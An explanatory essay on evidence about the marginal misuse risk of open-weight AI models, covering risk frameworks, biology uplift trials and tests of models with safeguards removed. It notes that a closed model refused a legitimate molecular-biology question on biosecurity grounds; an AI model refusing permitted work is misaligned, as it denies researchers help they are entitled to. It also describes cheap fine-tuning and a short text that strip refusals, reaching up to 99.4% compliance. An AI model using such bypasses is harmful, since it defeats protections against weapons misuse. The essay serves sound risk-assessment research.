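# Evidence on the marginal risk of open-weight AI models and its use in judging whether safety claims are sincere

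## The dispute over open weights and the marginal-risk framework

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output for a given input. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through a service such as a chatbot. The difference matters most when somebody wants to do harm, because the developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban an account, repair a filter or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up these powers. Copies sit on private machines that the developer cannot see, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests) by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little more. According to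 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which deters casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy.

A company that sells closed models gains if governments restrict open release. Open weights let rivals offer a similar service without paying to train a model, and let customers run one for the cost of the computing. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that tasks two models both solved every time cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Critics therefore say that warnings about open weights protect closed-model companies from competition. The people who give the warnings answer that the danger is real. Both could be right, since a warning can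 be true and also profit the company that gives it. To make progress, the two sides need some estimate of how much danger a release adds.

### Marginal risk and its six steps

In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 colleagues from universities, nonprofit organisations and technology companies proposed a way to make that estimate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. In their example, an open-weight language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. One researcher may call that dangerous and another may reply that the same information is on the internet, because they are comparing the model with different things.

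The marginal-risk framework adapts threat modelling from computer security. A complete analysis has six steps, illustrated here with spear phishing (scam emails tailored to the victim), one of the misuses the paper discusses.

1. **Threat identification.** The analyst names the misuse, the people who would commit it and their resources. Here that might be a scammer with little skill who leaves the writing to a model.
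2. **Existing risk.** How much harm does the misuse do without open-weight models? Scammers wrote personalised emails by hand long before, so the analyst needs to know how many people they already cheat.
3. **Existing defences.** Email services and operating systems filter out many scams, and the law punishes some of the rest.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Only now does the analyst ask what open-weight models add. A filter may stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, so cheaper writing matters only if more scams reach their victims.
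5. **Ease of defending against new risk.** Defenders adapt too, sometimes with the help of the same models, and the analyst has to estimate how far they can catch up.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, for example that existing filters will fail, or that writing the email was ever the expensive part.

The framework's rigor comes mostly from its second and third steps. Showing that a model will produce alarming text helps identify a threat, but is not on its own evidence of marginal risk.

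### Two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to two misuses and reached opposite verdicts.

One was automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers had done this for years with free tools, and defenders used the same tools to find and patch flaws first. The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the work with open-weight models. It was also unclear whether keeping models closed would help much. People often have legitimate reasons to ask a model to find a bug, so a company that monitors its users cannot easily tell an attacker from an engineer. When the authors gave the same flawed code to ChatGPT, which is closed, and Llama 2, which is open-weight, both spotted the flaw. Defenders also had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The authors judged the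 marginal risk low, on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

That verdict is now out of date. AISI reported in mid-2026 that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that April since its testing began in 2023. It also reported that leading open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months before them. These results measure only capability, and the framework also requires evidence of how well defenders have kept up, but the results are reason enough to redo the analysis.

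The other case was non-consensual intimate imagery, here meaning sexual images made by altering pictures of a real person. This harm also predates open-weight models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But users could fine-tune open-weight image models to depict a particular person, and once somebody had shared such a version, people with no expertise could use it. Users could also easily get round the developers' guardrails. Many of the models ran on a phone or a laptop, so nobody could realistically stop their spread, although platforms could still remove the images and the versions built to make them. The paper pointed to several real incidents and judged the marginal risk considerable.

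Older tools existed both for finding software flaws and for making fake images of people, so prior availability cannot explain the difference between the two cases. I think what the potential victim can do matters most. A program's owner can run the detection tool first and fix the flaw, but a person has no similar way to prevent a fake image of their face.

The paper did not analyze biological weapons in this way. It noted only that two controlled studies, from RAND and OpenAI, found no significant gain from using a language model over internet access, and that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack.

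### Incomplete studies and admitted limits

Kapoor and colleagues also chose one earlier study for each of seven misuses and scored it on the six steps. Only a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, addressed every step. Gopal and colleagues, who in 2023 tested an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, got full marks for identifying the threat, partial marks for covering existing defences, and none for the other four steps. In particular, they had not compared the model with information on the internet or considered that users can also get round the safeguards of closed models.

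An incomplete score means that the study alone does not show an increased marginal risk. The authors explain that it does not mean the study is flawed. An incomplete score also does not show that the risk is small, so the scores are not evidence that open release is safe. The standard was new, and the authors scored studies whether or not they had compared open-weight models with anything else. Some studies scored low only because their researchers had asked a different question.

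The framework has limits that its authors acknowledge. It offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, or to account for what is lost by withholding a model, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release one. It covers only known risks, and a footnote excludes scenarios in which AI systems take control from humans as speculative. A reader most worried about those scenarios could therefore accept every score without changing their view of open weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, also left out loss of control, arguing that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse. They wrote for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models.

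### How the baseline changes the answer

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds compared with a baseline, so it depends on which baseline the analyst uses. In a hypothetical example, an attacker succeeds 1% of the time with web search, 3% with the best open-weight model already available and 3.2% with a new one. The new model adds 2.2 percentage points compared with web search and 0.2 compared with the older model. If the baseline is a closed model of equal ability, the result depends on that model's safeguards. Open release adds the full 2.2 points if the safeguards reliably stop the attacker, who then uses web search instead, but almost nothing if the attacker can easily bypass them.

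Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use for marginal risk, according to a review in the workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. The paper separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that several companies allow themselves to weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. If companies also counted the models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024).

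The best-known objection to marginal risk is that many small additions can make a large one. If each release is compared with the one before it, every step can look harmless while the total risk grows. Twenty releases that each add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe together add one percentage point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts the point, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the process to a frog in slowly heating water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects outright the practice of judging an open release against the developer's previous one, calling it "a slippery slope".

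The objection's arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that each release adds risk. A second open-weight model no more capable than the first gives an attacker little that is new. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* overlooks this when it compares AI developers with biology laboratories whose poor security gives each a 1% chance a month of starting a pandemic. Ten such laboratories create ten separate chances of a leak, whereas ten equivalent models give attackers largely the same capabilities as one. Defences can also improve between releases and lower the total risk.

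But where models do keep improving, the objection succeeds against any policy that relies on the moving baseline alone. Comparing a release with what is already available shows what that release would change, which is what its developer needs to know when deciding whether to go ahead. Judging whether a whole series of releases has gone too far requires a fixed baseline and a limit on the total risk that society will accept.

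Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier and the heaviest for models beyond it, and they ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative progress calls for a different threshold. The review matters because, as the closed frontier rises, a model of any given ability falls further below it and qualifies for lighter checks, although it is as dangerous as before. Their framework also describes how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more broadly through its own service, and as full weights only after safety evaluations. Staging doesn't solve the problem of accumulating risk, but it lets developers gather safety evidence before the irreversible step of releasing the weights.

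### An estimate in expected deaths

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put numbers on the biological risk in 2025. He considered open-weight models capable enough to give significant help to amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a biological weapon. He guessed that releasing such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he took to have killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. With exactly 0.1, the sum is:

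0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

An expected death toll is an average over possible years, and the added risk would kill nobody in nearly all of them but millions in a few.

Greenblatt's own total is higher, about 100,000 expected deaths a year. At 30 million deaths per pandemic, that would require an added chance of about 0.33 percentage points. Deadlier pandemics could account for part of the difference, and he also thought one widely reported attack might inspire others. He called the estimate very uncertain and said it depended heavily on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists there are. The baseline is a world in which nobody releases open-weight models of this ability and closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Once one such model is public, or if the closed models' safeguards are poor, the next release adds much less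 risk. The added chance is a guess, and the result is proportional to it, so 0.01 percentage points would give 3,000 expected deaths by the same calculation.

The marginal-risk framework does not weigh benefits, but Greenblatt's conclusion depended on them. He thought releasing these models was probably still good on balance, because outside researchers could use them to study how to keep far more powerful systems under human control, and because the public would better understand what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction mattered a lot. He would not campaign for such releases, given the deaths he expected, but he also advised people whose main concern is takeover not to campaign against them.

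### The NTIA report of July 2024

The US government had by then used marginal risk to make a decision. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required a report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, produced *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Its analysis centered on what open weights add and on whether policies should target these models or AI risks in general.

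It concluded that the government should not restrict the availability of weights for now because, according to a summary by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, the evidence was insufficient to justify restrictions. This put the burden of proof on the case for restrictions, without finding that open-weight models are safe. The agency recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and then act if necessary. FedScoop reported that the evidence might come from compulsory audits and disclosures, and that the eventual action could include restrictions on access. Waiting for evidence has a drawback specific to open weights, since any later restriction would come too late for weights that people had already downloaded.

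## Tests of open models with their safeguards removed

Evaluators can test an open-weight model as an attacker might use it, by removing its safeguards and seeing what help it gives. The released version is a poor guide to the model's risk because users can remove its refusals by changing the weights. But testing an altered model cannot by itself show uplift, which is how much better people do at a task because they have the model. Measuring uplift requires a control group that attempts the same task without the model, because people who get most of the way to a dangerous plan with a chatbot might have got just as far with a search engine.

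### The 1918 influenza hackathon

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access…*, reported on a hackathon at MIT. Most of these researchers worked at MIT or at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Seventeen participants had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The organisers sought people whose training ranged from no biology to graduate study in synthetic biology, but no virologists. They chose this virus because its modern descendants have left most people with some immunity. They estimated a chance of about 95% that it would fail to spread, so a real attacker would have little reason to want it.

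Each participant questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, a Meta model that was then the largest language model with public weights. The "Base" version had Meta's safeguards. Outside developers had altered the "Spicy" version to answer any request. The researchers then trained the "Spicy" version a little further on published virology papers, which made no appreciable difference.

Participants had to play a bioterrorist who states his intentions in every question, which no real attacker would do. Llama 2 would usually refuse such a blatant question, but its safeguards were weak enough that a carefully worded one could get past them. Participants therefore had to be blatant so that Base would behave like a future model with reliable safeguards. Spicy represented that same future model with its safeguards removed.

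Eleven of the seventeen followed the instruction closely. Base almost always refused their requests, while Spicy nearly always tried to answer, often after a remark about ethics or the law. The authors had privately worked out several routes to the virus and listed the key information for each, and they checked the chat logs against this list. Nobody obtained everything needed for any route, although one participant came very close. (In the abstract, the authors make the stronger claim that "some participants" got nearly all the key information.) When the authors asked Spicy for the items that participants had missed, it supplied every one. But the authors knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer, while the participants lost a lot of time to invented facts and citations.

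Altering Llama-2-70B also cost only about $200. Gopal and colleagues estimated that an individual would pay $3–6 million to rent the computers needed to train the original model. Only one person has to pay for the alteration, because anyone can copy the result.

### Which of the paper's claims survive

The paper argues that people can remove the safeguards from released weights, that future models will be dangerous without safeguards, and that developers who release weights should be liable for catastrophes. The hackathon is relevant mainly to the first claim.

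The paper said that existing models had arguably not crossed the threshold at which unrestricted access does more harm than good, but added, "Future models will." Its reasoning was that models were improving quickly and that a model able to tutor well-meaning biologists can also tutor malicious ones.

The liability proposal borrows from the law on nuclear power plants, whose owners pay for any damage regardless of fault. A developer who released weights, or failed to stop their theft, would pay for deaths or economic damage above a set threshold, no matter who misused the model. The developer would also have to buy insurance, and premiums would rise with the model's biological capability. Without such a law, the authors expected liability to fall on the unknown person who had altered the model.

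Critics objected mainly that the study had no group with only internet access. Comparing its two models doesn't make up for this, because participants used both at once, could also search the web, and could use an answer from either model to write their next question. The logs show that Spicy was more forthcoming than Base, but not how far participants would have got without either model.

A co-author, replying to a critic online and not speaking for the whole team, largely accepted this. The co-author agreed that a control group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. The co-author also conceded that the paper did not establish that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but stood by the claim about future models. On this view, a language model matters mainly as a cheap expert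 who can explain an experiment and say what to check when it fails, and less as a store of facts.

The critic replied that closed models give the same kind of tutoring, since most questions about laboratory work look innocent. I find this a stronger objection to the paper's policy than the missing control group. If the danger lies in ordinary laboratory advice, refusing blatant requests stops little of it, and keeping the weights closed helps only to the extent that the developer can spot a suspicious pattern among innocent-looking questions. Another commenter thought that practical skill and equipment were the real barriers, but we can't tell from chat logs whether that is true.

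The claim about removing safeguards still stands as a finding, but the claim about future models remains a prediction, and the hackathon added little support for it beyond the argument about tutoring. The case for liability depends on that prediction and on how much risk society should accept in return for open models. It would also be difficult to put into practice. Under the paper's proposal, a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would have no insurance cost, but an insurer would need an estimate of the added risk to identify such models, and the study did not provide one. The critic expected the requirement to work as a ban.

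### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, which Fortune (2025) described as its first open model since GPT-2. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that the model needed more safety tests before release, according to heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two released versions.

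These tests assumed a much stronger attacker than the hackathon did, one with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to stop refusing, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero while it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking.

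The released version of gpt-oss is a poor guide to what the model can do once altered. It scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but the altered version beat the human expert score of about 20%.

The closed baseline was OpenAI's own o3, for biology in a version that did not refuse. The open-weight baselines were three Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss compared with them as follows on the four main biology tests:

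| Test | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |

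On further biology tests run with SecureBio, the altered model scored roughly the same as o3 on average and about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It scored below o3 on every hacking test.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models without significantly advancing them. They wrote that this finding contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability, the company's term for a model that could, among other things, meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

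The comparison with other open-weight models is fairly convincing despite its main flaw, which is that OpenAI altered only its own model. The other three would probably have scored higher after the same changes, which would have made the added risk from gpt-oss look even smaller. The conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below High is harder to check. The researchers acknowledged that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more capability out of the model.

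METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the method before the release, also found that the older o3 already beat the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. A model's classification might therefore depend heavily on the fourth, the test on published protocols. METR asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

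Nobody in these experiments attempted a task with and without the model, so the experiments, like the hackathon, do not measure uplift. Unlike the hackathon, they have a baseline, and they suit the narrower question of whether one more open-weight model adds much to those already available. Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, because small increases can accumulate.

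### Biological evidence on open-weight models in 2026

OpenAI hoped that its method would guide other developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of open weights. But in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

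Governments have tested the leading Chinese models, but have focused more on hacking. One example is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing bodies. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had launched Kimi K3 that July and planned to publish its weights within days.

The gap between open and closed models allows a rough estimate of open models' capability in biology. CAISI tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, roughly level with the closed models of August 2025, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. By then OpenAI was treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology. If the gap in biology resembles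 the overall gap, open-weight models reached about that level in spring 2026, less than a year after OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below it.

The closed models have since improved further. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, and the model beat the human expert score on every test of biological knowledge. SecureBio's public results, which span more than three years, show that frontier models have passed the expert baselines and are still improving. The 2023 prediction about capability therefore looks right, but trials with people are needed to find out whether such scores translate into help for a real attacker.

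The gap between open and closed models may already be small on harmless questions. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded several models' reports on a technique for preparing clinical samples. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got 85% and the closed Claude Opus 5 got 75%, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. This is an anecdote, with one question and one grader, and Kimi K3 got only 75% at a lower effort setting. But it does illustrate how strict safeguards sometimes lead legitimate researchers to use open models instead.

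Some models will answer dangerous questions without any alteration. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 unmodified models on hazardous biology requests. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of them, compared with 96.4% for the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6. But closed models also varied widely, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused only 28.1%. Analysts who use "closed models" as the baseline for marginal risk therefore have to specify which ones.

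High refusal rates can also be misleading. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Moonshot's newest model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its safeguards.

### Whether safeguards can survive modification

If developers could build safeguards that users could not remove, much of the case against open weights would disappear. Researchers have tried to train models to resist tampering, and often report that their defences withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Outside testers have found the defences weaker. According to Casper and colleagues, the best ones hold for only several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Even if a defence lasted for thousands of steps, an attacker might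 need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome it.

A more promising approach is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats and made the knowledge harder to restore. But one such model could still answer questions about these threats when given a relevant text. OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company roughly halved the biology-related data in training, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

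The most direct evidence on how durable data filtering is comes from protein models, which are trained on protein sequences. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models of different sizes. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but stayed about as good at other tasks, and strict filtering worked better in larger models. Fine-tuning then restored the lost performance, and cost about $80 in computing time even for the largest model. A collaboration described in Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* also found that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered biological models, where common techniques can recover it.

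The $80 figure does not apply directly to chatbots. The largest protein model in the study had 3 billion parameters, while Moonshot describes its newest Kimi models as 3-trillion-class, a thousand times larger. The cost of undoing the filter rose with model size, and the attacker also needed suitable data. AISI judged in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that filtering often takes significantly more computing to undo than safeguards added after training. Filtering may therefore stop a casual user or delay a more serious one.

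Moonshot has begun to use the same approach against hacking. It removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), and said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". However, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it may retain what K3 learned about hacking unless Moonshot also filtered K3's data.

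## Controlled comparisons with internet access alone

Two trials with human participants appeared in January 2024. Both had the internet-only control group that the MIT hackathon lacked.

### RAND's attack-planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported an exercise by the research organisation RAND, using language models from summer 2023. Twelve teams of three each played attackers in one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per member. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had "LLM A" and one also had "LLM B", which RAND did not identify further.

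Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and 7 or more counted as satisfactory. They met for two days to argue over their first scores before giving final ones. RAND then combined each plan's biological and operational scores into a "viability" score, using the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together. One team with LLM A got 5.50 for biology and 4.75 for operations:

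√(5.50 × 4.75) = √26.125 ≈ 5.11

This method gives uneven plans a lower score than an ordinary average would. Another LLM A team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37 instead of 2.88.

| Scenario | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
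| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, slightly below the 3.52 of the four teams without one, and no team's plan was satisfactory. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64).

This is a null result (no statistically significant difference), and with twelve teams it rules out very little. The scores in the table give a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues thought that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had access to a model, and they wanted future studies to use more teams.

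Three extra teams, all with a model, worked on scenario 3. Two of them knew little about biology or language models and scored 1.25 and 2.12, which were among the three lowest scores of all fifteen teams. The third was skilled at jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and had the highest score, 5.24. The model does not seem to be the reason for that score, since the researchers attributed the team's biology result to careful reading of published papers, and the team had not relied on the model for its central tactics. The score is also less reliable than the others because only four experts graded the plan and it did not go through the formal adjudication, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar drop would have put the team in second place.

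Safeguards also affected the exercise. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users often went back to Google. Someone using an open-weight model altered to remove its safeguards would not have faced those refusals. But refusals can't fully explain the results, because LLM B answered more freely and its teams scored lower. Those teams spent time checking its answers, or failed to check them.

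Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the researchers as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" when the attacker is not a state. A study of twelve teams is too small to support so firm a claim. The report itself was more careful, noting that the study had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker and advising monitoring of newer models.

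### OpenAI's study and the dispute over its statistics

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial. It included fifty experts with biology PhDs and professional lab experience, and fifty student-level participants who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the student-level participants used the standard model and spent some of their time trying to bypass its safeguards.

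Participants worked alone, for up to five hours, on five written tasks covering different stages of an attack. The graders did not know who had used the model. On a 10-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores also rose, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, although OpenAI cautioned that this might partly reflect language models' tendency to write long answers. GPT-4 did not save time or make the tasks feel easier.

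OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift", since none of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The correction exists because a researcher who runs enough tests will eventually find something by luck. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of people would make 50 tests. If the model had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

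1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, the threshold for each would be 0.1%. This keeps false alarms rare but makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

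Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the footnote contained the real result. He wrote that the correction is meant for researchers who make many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, but this study had an obvious one, that people with a language model would be more accurate. He added that a study cannot prove the absence of an effect, especially with 25 people in each group.

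Marcus is right that the corrected tests do not answer the main question well, though some of his supporting evidence is weaker. The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to getting five tails in five coin flips, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few strong participants in one group could raise several results at once. He also noted that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 passed a threshold on one task, compared with one of the 25 without it. If five of the fifty were going to pass anyway, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

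There is also reason to be cautious about total accuracy. Statistical corrections are meant to guard against picking the most favourable test after seeing the data, and Marcus himself asked for a larger follow-up with a single test that the researchers register in advance. Until then, the study is best read as weak evidence of uplift for experts using a model without safeguards.

OpenAI conceded much of this. It said the study had low statistical power, meaning it could have detected only very large effects. It also said that in safety testing a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, whereas standard statistical methods mostly guard against false alarms. A company that took this seriously would not treat a statistically non-significant result as reassurance.

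### The trial that would measure open release

Neither study measured the marginal risk of open weights. Both estimated how much a model helps people who already have internet access, but a decision about publishing weights also depends on what attackers can already get from closed models. OpenAI's study came closest because its experts used a version of GPT-4 that resembled an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. But no experts used the standard version for comparison, and the students can't serve as that comparison because they differed from the experts in training as well as in the model they used.

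A trial that answered the question would randomly assign people to three groups:

- internet only
- internet and a closed model with its safeguards
- internet and an open-weight model with its safeguards removed

Suppose the plans scored 30 out of 100 for the group with internet access alone, 40 for the group with the closed model, and 60 for the group with the altered model. The altered model would add 30 points over internet access alone but only 20 over the closed model. If the closed-model group got past the safeguards and scored 58, open release would add only 2 points.

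Participants in such a trial should be free to attempt jailbreaks, as an attacker would. The developer should be free to ban them, or the trial would understate how much protection a closed model offers. Comparing an open and a closed model of equal ability would isolate the effect of the safeguards, while comparing the best available model of each kind would show what an attacker gains in practice. Even a perfect trial would cover only part of the marginal-risk framework, since it would not measure how many people want to carry out an attack or how well defences would hold.

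A study with three groups needs more participants than a study with two, but recruiting them is possible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study with 527 teams in three groups, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The baseline was again internet access.

### Stronger results on written and computer-based tasks

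The 2024 null results were influential for a while. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review, concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to plan, compared with the internet. Few developers ran new trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with running one. It listed none for Meta, DeepSeek or Zhipu (now Z.AI), all of which had released open-weight models.

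Anthropic reported its trial in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, users of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and users of Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic calculated as 2.53 times the control score. Every participant still made critical errors.

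Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 was below that, but close enough that the company could not rule out the need for stricter protections, so it switched them on as a precaution. Anthropic also set an upper threshold, saying that an uplift of five times, or a raw gain of 0.8, would create significant additional risk. No model could have reached either figure, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of four times and a gain of 0.75.

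Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) called these results an important update to a 2023 experiment with a similar design, evidently RAND's, that had found no significant difference. Better models probably explain part of the change. But some of it may come from the missing safeguards, since RAND's participants faced refusals and Anthropic's did not. The lack of refusals makes Anthropic's trial a better guide to an open-weight model of the same ability that has been altered to remove its safeguards.

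Trials of later models have had similar results. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, participants in a virology trial scored 0.27 on average without a model and up to 0.68 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic has also become less confident that its models can't meaningfully help sophisticated users with dangerous research. WDBO, a news station, quoted a 2026 Anthropic report as saying that the company's 2025 models were well below the level needed to do so, but that for current models "the evidence is no longer certain".

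The largest gains came in a study by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without several leading models from mid-2025. They reported that the models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the change. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

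Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On a virology test, for example, they averaged 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without models. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The models made no clear difference on one benchmark, where the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the models' advantage, which would mean that the models helped in large part by finding the right source.

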